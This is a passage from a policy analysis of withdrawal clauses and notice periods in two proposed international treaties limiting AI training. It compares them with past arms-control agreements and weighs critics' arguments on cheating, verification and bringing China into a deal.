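| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | 3 months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003; many states dispute it |
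| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | US left in 2002 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 90 days | None |
| New START | 10 years, extended by 5 | 3 months | None, but Russia suspended its participation |

The requirement of extraordinary events is weaker than it sounds, because the party that wants to leave decides whether they have happened. The notice period matters more, and the two proposals use it for different purposes. MIRI's 12 months would give the remaining parties time to make sure that the departing country could not build dangerous systems. Finke wants parties to be able to leave before an outsider overtakes them. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so he wants members to be able to leave in the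 same time, which is shorter than the notice periods in most of the 86 agreements he uses for comparison.

This reasoning assumes that at least one country outside the agreement has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. If none did, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether. His estimate would also change if data centres became faster to build, or if members could detect a new one well before it was finished.

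A longer notice period also gives a new president more opportunity to cancel a withdrawal that the previous president began. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. With 12 months' notice, a new US president could cancel a withdrawal begun at any time in the predecessor's last year in office, but with four months' notice, only one begun in the last four months. If a president gave notice on taking office in January 2029, the US would be out that May under Finke's terms and in January 2030 under MIRI's.

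A notice period extends an agreement's life if the departing government keeps complying during it. In the invented example of a president acting alone, four months' notice would raise the expected time in force over 20 years from 3.6 to 3.9 years, and 12 months' notice would raise it to 4.5. But the US stopped carrying out the Paris Agreement long before its first withdrawal took effect, and a government determined to restart an AI training programme might also stop complying before its notice period ended.

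The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by requiring the departing country to give up its chips, a condition the draft acknowledges goes beyond the precedents it identifies. The US would have to disable or hand over nearly all the computing power its AI companies use. Congress would have to authorise and fund that, and a government that wanted to leave to develop AI would have a strong reason to refuse. The threat of force might deter a small country but would be much less credible against the US or China.

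Finke acknowledges that his five-year limit has a different weakness, because developers who expected the agreement to end could spend the five years preparing to expand. The end date also makes leaving very easy under domestic law. A president who opposed the agreement could decline to extend it, without sending a notice that Congress or a court might challenge. Extending it might require a new vote, unless the original approval covered an extension, as the Senate's consent to New START did.

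His plan to settle the relaxation conditions later also resembles the agreement to agree in the methyl bromide case. If US law set the training limit at a specific number and the parties later agreed to relax it, American companies would still be bound until Congress or an authorised agency changed that number.

### The case for easy exit

Governments may accept stronger limits in an agreement if they know they can leave it. Finke argues that views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than views on most other subjects, so states will want a plausible way out. Without one, they may break the agreement instead of leaving it openly. Computing power is also only a rough measure of danger. If researchers found a reliable way to make powerful systems safe, a treaty limiting computing power that was almost impossible to end could delay medical and economic benefits for years.

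Exit terms can therefore change an agreement's chance of approval as well as the risk that it ends. Suppose that strict terms reduced the yearly risk of ending for an agreement approved by Congress from 5 percent to 2 percent. In the invented example, where the chance of approval is 50 percent without strict terms, they would increase the agreement's expected time in force over 20 years only if that chance stayed above about 39 percent. Opposition from senators worried about being unable to withdraw could easily push it lower.

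Some critics think the US should not accept binding limits at all. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025, in Lawfare) argues that states cheat when their security is at stake and that authoritarian rivals would use an agreement to catch up. It also argues that monitoring AI would be much harder than monitoring nuclear weapons, because inspectors would probably need access to models, data and private code, which neither companies nor governments would want to give. On this view, the US would then restrain itself while China carried on. McBride and Thierer still favour dialogue on AI safety.

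The record on cheating partly supports them. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. But it also destroyed 1,846 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, while the US destroyed 846, and inspectors verified the destruction. The US later accused Russia of violating that treaty too, with a missile Russia tested after inspections ended in 2001. Authoritarian states can keep binding agreements, at least while others can check their compliance.

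How much this helps with AI depends on what inspectors have to see. The MIRI draft relies mainly on finding and monitoring chips, which are easier to count than algorithms. But it would also require developers to show inspectors their code and data before larger permitted runs, so McBride and Thierer's objection still applies. If monitoring is likely to be poor, a party has good reason to want a quick exit when it suspects cheating.

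An easier exit might also help bring China in. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US should threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, is more pessimistic in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. He estimates that the US is six months to a year ahead, and he finds no case in which a trailing power accepted limits on a strategically critical technology before it had concluded that the race was lost. A five-year limit would be less permanent than MIRI's, so China might find it easier to accept. The US might find it harder to accept, because China could use the five years to improve its algorithms and come out closer to the lead.

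The parties could set different exit terms for different obligations. For example, they could let a country leave the training limit after four months but require it to keep reporting large training runs and admitting inspectors for 12 months. The departing country could then respond to an outsider or a cheating partner, while the others could still see what it was doing. This would work in the US only if the reporting duty was in a statute that did not expire with the training limit.
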